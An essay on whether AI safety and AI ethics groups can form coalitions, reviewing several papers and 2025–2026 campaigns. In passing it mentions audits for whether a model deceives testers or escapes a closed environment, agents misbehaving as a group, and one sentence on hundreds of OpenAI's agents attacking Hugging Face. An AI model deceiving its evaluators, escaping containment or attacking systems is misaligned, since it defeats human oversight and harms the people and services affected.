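Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed instead distinguishing "intellectualists", who develop AI because it interests them, from "societalists", who care about its effects on society. Baum suggested that societalists from both sides persuade more AI researchers to care about those effects and support research and policies that help in both the near and the long term. This new division doesn't end the old dispute, and people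 who care about AI's effects on society can also disagree about how fast to develop it. Marc Andreessen, for example, cares about those effects and concludes that developers should go faster.

A year later Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the split a mistake. They argued that policies and habits of cooperation formed now could affect what happens much later, so anyone worried about the long term should follow work on privacy and bias. People working on present problems could in turn use the other camp's forecasts and contingency plans. This is a good reason for each camp to read the other's work, but a safety researcher could accept the whole argument and still spend all their funding on alignment.

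### Agreeing on a policy but not on the reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people back the same decision for different reasons and leave the deeper dispute open. Such agreements suit cases where nobody can settle the dispute soon but something has to be done in the meantime. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about this way.

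Independent audits are a good example. Suppose a bill would make AI companies open their large models and their records to outside auditors every year. Four people might support it:

| Supporter | Reason | What the auditor would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety campaigner | A company may overlook or hide signs that it is losing control of a model | Whether the model deceives testers or breaks out of a closed environment |
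| AI ethics researcher | A good average can hide errors that fall on one group | Error rates for each group |
| Illustrator | She can't find out whether a company copied her pictures | Records of the training data |
| Data worker | Nobody outside the contractor can check what it says about pay and counselling | Payslips, hours and access to care |

The safety campaigner may think that bias matters little next to extinction, and the illustrator may think that superintelligence is science fiction. They can still campaign for the same bill, provided that it contains all four checks. If the bill only requires auditors to assess "risks", the company and its auditor will decide which risks to look at, and they are unlikely to check payslips in Nairobi.

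Stix and Maas warn against agreeing on vague principles such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which they contrast with a real agreement, such as a certification scheme with named tests. A vague principle is worse than an open dispute, because people stop arguing and still have no rule.

Even a precise agreement can easily break down. If a far more powerful model passed all four checks, the safety campaigner might still want the company to hold it back, while the other three would already have what they wanted. Stix and Maas also regard such agreements as stopgaps. Two groups that rush into one may cut short a conversation that would have led both to a better policy.

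Stix and Maas use three historical cases to argue that unity helps. In 2003 a public quarrel between two nanotechnology pioneers, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, left people with a caricature of their field, which arguably lost political influence. By contrast, biologists and lawyers who met at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on shared standards for genetic engineering. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s stuck to a concrete policy goal and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. Three cases picked to support an argument can't prove much, and all of them involved mainly experts. The fight against federal preemption in 2025 is a closer match because performers and unions also took part.

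Stix and Maas list four promising areas: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and protection from surveillance and manipulation. Data work and copyright are not on the list.

### Small harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) tries to resolve part of the theoretical dispute that Stix and Maas set aside. Most arguments about existential risk concern a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligence suddenly wipes out humanity or cripples it for good. Kasirzadeh adds an "accumulative" kind, in which smaller harms from many AI systems gradually weaken the institutions society relies on, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

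Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040 that involves no superintelligence. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people who trust no source of news begin to riot, governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

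The danger comes from several defences weakening at once. Suppose three things keep a long blackout from turning into chaos: backup power, working banks and news that people believe. If each has a 1% chance of failing (the figures here are invented), independently of the others, all three fail in one blackout in a million. If years of smaller harms raise each chance to 10%, all three fail in one blackout in a thousand. A tenfold rise in each chance therefore makes the combined failure a thousand times more likely. The risk is higher still if one failure causes the next, as in Kasirzadeh's story.

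Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted it. But the world recovered from COVID-19, so the pandemic is better evidence that a crisis can spread everywhere than that it can be permanent. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity an advantage because it shows regulators where to monitor. That would be more convincing if anyone knew what to measure, and Kasirzadeh leaves the critical thresholds to later work.

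Based on this theory, Kasirzadeh wants central oversight of the most advanced AI, similar to the control of nuclear weapons, combined with many separate bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find. Such a system could include both a regulator that deals with discrimination and an institute that tests for loss of control.

The theory is a better basis for an alliance with some partners than with others. Safety campaigners who accept it have their own reason to fight disinformation and surveillance. But Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every social harm has existential implications, and it is hard to see how an illustrator losing a book cover commission would help bring down a power grid. Campaigners who support the illustrator's demand only as a way to prevent extinction may drop it if they find a quicker way to do so.

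### A common opponent

People who disagree about the risks of AI may still agree on whom to oppose. Whether chatbots merely mimic language or are early superintelligences, the same few companies decide what to build, and everyone else has to live with the result. On this view, all the harms come from unaccountable power, so both camps should want to slow research on the most powerful systems, reduce the hype, and give the public a say in which systems get built. Broad coalitions have held back experiments in cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight and, in some regions, genetically modified crops, though their members often had little else in common.

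The argument does bring people together. Meredith Whittaker endorsed a declaration with six principles against the concentration of power, even though it also dealt with superintelligence. But the argument doesn't cover everyone who does the harm. Screenwriters bargain with film studios, and data workers get their orders from outsourcing firms, so a law that only curbed the AI giants would leave both groups with problems they already have. Breaking up a giant could also turn one laboratory into several that race one another.

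### Problems before communities

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend starting with shared research problems. They doubt that anyone can merge the two communities, which have different priorities and funders, or reconcile their moral outlooks. They also doubt that anyone should, because separate groups may discover things that a merged one would miss.

One problem they propose is how to keep many AI systems safe when they act together. Safety researchers point out that agents that behave well alone may behave badly as a group. Ethics researchers have a related worry that agents built from the same components can share the same flaw. If every landlord in a city used such agents to screen tenants, a person wrongly rejected by one might be unable to rent anywhere in the city. Only six of the 163 papers that dealt most closely with both fields took up this subject. The collection ends in July 2025,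 a year before hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in attacking Hugging Face.

Public oversight is another possible basis for a coalition. Of the papers that bridge the two fields, 13 of the 38 from safety discuss the knowledge and authority that overseers need, but only one of the 21 from ethics does. This is surprising, because ethics researchers were auditing products long before most safety institutes existed. The gap may partly reflect chance or sorting errors, since the numbers are small and a language model sorted the papers by theme without an independent check.

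Starting with problems suits researchers, who can write a paper together and then go back to their own departments, but a union has to know what a joint campaign will do for its members. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also deliberately left out goals that may be incompatible, and those goals raise some of the hardest questions for a coalition.

### When one partner's remedy harms another

If a government allowed only three firms to train the most powerful models, it would be easier to stop them racing. They would need only three agreements, one for each pair of rivals, whereas 20 firms would need 190. Inspectors could also watch three firms closely. But a data worker whose account one firm had closed would have only two other possible clients, and novelists selling licences would have only three possible buyers. Kenya's outsourcing trade has already been hurt by losing one large customer.

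A government could attach conditions to such a privilege, including living wages at the firms' contractors and payment for training data. Everyone would get something from this bargain, but it would depend on the government's willingness to enforce the conditions against companies it had just made more powerful.

Open models pose a similar problem. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, anyone can download and run the model. Outside researchers can then audit it without asking permission, and speakers of a language that companies ignore can adapt it. Users are also protected if the company changes its policy. But a criminal can remove the safeguards, and an artist who later wins in court can't get back the copies people have downloaded. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see this as a dispute over how much central control of AI is justified. Intermediate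 options include giving auditors and researchers access first, but somebody still has to choose the researchers.

Other conflicts are smaller. A company that scans chats for people planning an attack may protect the public, but it may also have contractors' staff read private conversations. Some conflicts are mathematical. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a proof that making a learning system both robust and private is harder than achieving either one alone. Partners who discover such a conflict halfway through a campaign will probably suspect bad faith, so it would help them to list the likely conflicts before the campaign starts.

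### Dilution or insularity

Even compatible demands compete for attention, since a politician will remember only two or three. Many safety campaigners fear that a broad movement would drop theirs. Anton Leicht made this case in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, shortly before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in 2025.

Leicht argues that useful safety rules change with the technology, but movements find it hard to change their demands. A movement built around a limit of 10^25 calculations would, within a few years, have been defending an unworkable rule. Supporters also can't see whether the risk of extinction has fallen, whereas road safety campaigners can count deaths and use the figures to decide when to move on from seat belts to speed limits. Leicht expects an AI safety movement without such a measure to drift towards issues its members can see and already care about, such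 as jobs, discrimination or the environment.

He adds that politicians discount public anger if they think donors have manufactured it. He thinks senators rejected preemption because the opposition looked genuine. A movement also has to answer for its most extreme members. The Center for AI Safety, for example, hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its work with the public. It parted with him little more than two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the language.

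Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (ordinary people), published in April 2026, answers that staying small has harmed safety campaigners more. It describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco that drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. In a 2025 poll, extinction came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy, who builds alliances with the left for Humans First, told Transformer that Congress is bound to act on AI and that the groups that organise will shape what it does. Some insiders agree. In a survey of 17 safety experts about the field's mistakes, the main complaints were that it was too theoretical and too insular. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that when safety researchers built their own intellectual world, they gave up some of the strengths of universities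 along with the drawbacks.

A British experiment supports the case for a broader message. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, human extinction scored 14 out of 100, the lowest of any harm. This suggests that other harms are better for recruiting people, but it doesn't address Leicht's worry about what happens to the movement's demands once those people have joined.

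The climate movement offers one way to address immediate and long-term harms together. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits it with linking immediate harms, such as traffic pollution, to the long-term danger. Cleaner traffic helps a child with asthma and also slows warming. Demanding audits of AI could similarly address both kinds of harm, but demanding a permanent ban on superintelligence could not, since the ban would not restrict existing software.

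*AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay from 2026, claims that almost no major safety organisation has done any coalition-building. The Future of Life Institute is the obvious exception, and its experience so far has been the opposite of what Leicht predicted. The declaration of March 2026 kept the limits on superintelligence but left out copyright, data workers' pay and discrimination. It is unclear whether anyone proposed including these at the New Orleans meeting and was turned down. Either way, the coalition has so far diluted the weaker partners' demands more than those of the institute, which paid for the meeting.

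Leicht prefers narrow groups that each keep to their own subject, such as artists working on copyright. The idea has merit, since an artists' association is unlikely to neglect copyright. But he recommends these groups partly because they supply "cloud cover and political muscle" for safety policy, and he likes that outsiders wouldn't see them as mainly concerned with safety. An artists' association could fairly ask what it would get in return.

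### Being used, and refusing allies

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call one version of this problem "superficial co-optation", in which people mention another community's concerns to deflect criticism and then carry on as before. This can happen even when people mean well. McCoy told Transformer that a movement should put the people most affected at its centre because they will fight the hardest. The article lists content moderators in Nairobi among the people the safety community represents least. McCoy's reason is honest, but it applies only while the fight lasts, and a moderator may need counselling for years afterwards.

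Partners are most likely to drop one another at the end of a negotiation. Suppose the sponsor of the audit bill can get the last five votes by deleting the check on payslips. The safety campaigner would still get nearly everything she wanted and would be tempted to accept. The coalition can guard against this by agreeing in advance that nobody will trade away another partner's clause without asking. The data workers might even agree to the deletion if they received something else in return.

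Some potential partners have good reasons to stay out of a coalition. A Chinese researcher in an American laboratory can hardly be expected to share a stage with Steve Bannon, who wants to send her home. An author may refuse to join any campaign that takes Anthropic's money. People in AI safety have doubts about the AI companies too. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, compared their origins to a world in which people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

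But a coalition that refuses to work with the right gives up Republican votes, and the Senate could not have rejected preemption 99–1 without them. Partners can limit that loss by cooperating on the vote and keeping everything else separate. Two groups can write to the same senator about the same clause without sharing a stage, a logo or a donor. However, groups that never meet can't hold one another to a promise.

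### Who may speak for data workers and artists?

A promise to ask data workers before trading away their clause means little unless somebody is entitled to answer for them. Anyone may still report what Sama's workers earned, and an actor may describe how a digital replica affected his career. A researcher may also repeat the Data Labelers Association's demands if she says whose they are. But she can't decide that the association will settle for counselling without a living wage, because only the members' representatives can make that decision.

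The same rule applies to celebrities. Joseph Gordon-Levitt can sign a statement for himself, and SAG-AFTRA can sign one for actors, who elect its leaders, but illustrators have chosen neither to represent them. Gordon-Levitt could still help illustrators by using his fame to get their association into a meeting it could not otherwise attend.

Someone who shares a group's background still needs a mandate from the group to represent it. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and runs a programme for people who make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that a solution designed without brown people would not benefit him. He asked, "how do you know how I feel?" His complaint is fair, and he is well placed to notice what a group of Californians has missed, but India's data workers haven't chosen him to bargain for them.

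Most data workers and freelance artists belong to no organisation. The Data Labelers Association can speak with authority for its members, but it is only the best available guide to what other Kenyan labellers think. A coalition could supplement the association's views with a survey, or pay a randomly chosen panel of workers to discuss a draft. Either would show what unorganised workers think, but those workers would still have no one to negotiate for them.

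Members of an organisation also disagree with each other. About one in twelve of the actors who voted on the 2026 contract voted against it, and it covers them anyway. Authors could opt out of the Anthropic settlement, but members can't opt out of a law, so a spokesperson who supports one should at least say how the members voted and what the minority wanted.

Some disagreements don't need settling. Artists who would sell Midjourney a licence and artists who would refuse at any price both gain if companies must disclose their training data, so their association can campaign for disclosure and let each artist decide whether to sell. Data workers may disagree about whether to make a disturbing job safer or automate it, but a year's pay for anyone who loses the job would help either way. A researcher who thinks a group's members have chosen badly can say so under her own name, but the coalition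 should still take the group's demands from its elected officers.

### Signs of a fair alliance

Outsiders can't see whether partners respect one another, but they can look at budgets, voting rules and drafts.

| What to look at | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Each partner controls a share and keeps it if it disagrees | One partner pays for everything and can stop at any time |
| Decisions | Each partner can block changes to its own demands | Partners see the text when it is ready to sign |
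| Final text | Each partner's main demand is there, or the partner has explained why it gave it up | One partner's demands survive and the others' become a phrase in the preamble |

The sums need not be large. The Future of Life Institute's advertising campaign for the declaration had a budget of up to $8 million. A tenth of that, $800,000, is more than DAIR received in Humanity AI's first round of grants, and would pay for translators, flights and the wages that data workers lose when they attend a meeting. But a small association that depends on an ally's money may be afraid to contradict that ally, so the ally should not require it to sign anything in return.

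Giving partners a seat in decisions matters only if they can change the result. But giving every partner a veto over the whole text would block too many drafts. If ten partners each had an independent 90% chance of accepting a draft, all ten would accept it only 35% of the time. A veto limited to a partner's own demands would block fewer drafts and still prevent trades that remove demands such as the payslip check.

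The final text is the easiest to judge because it is public. Anyone can compare the next declaration or bill with the Data Labelers Association's demands and count how many it includes.
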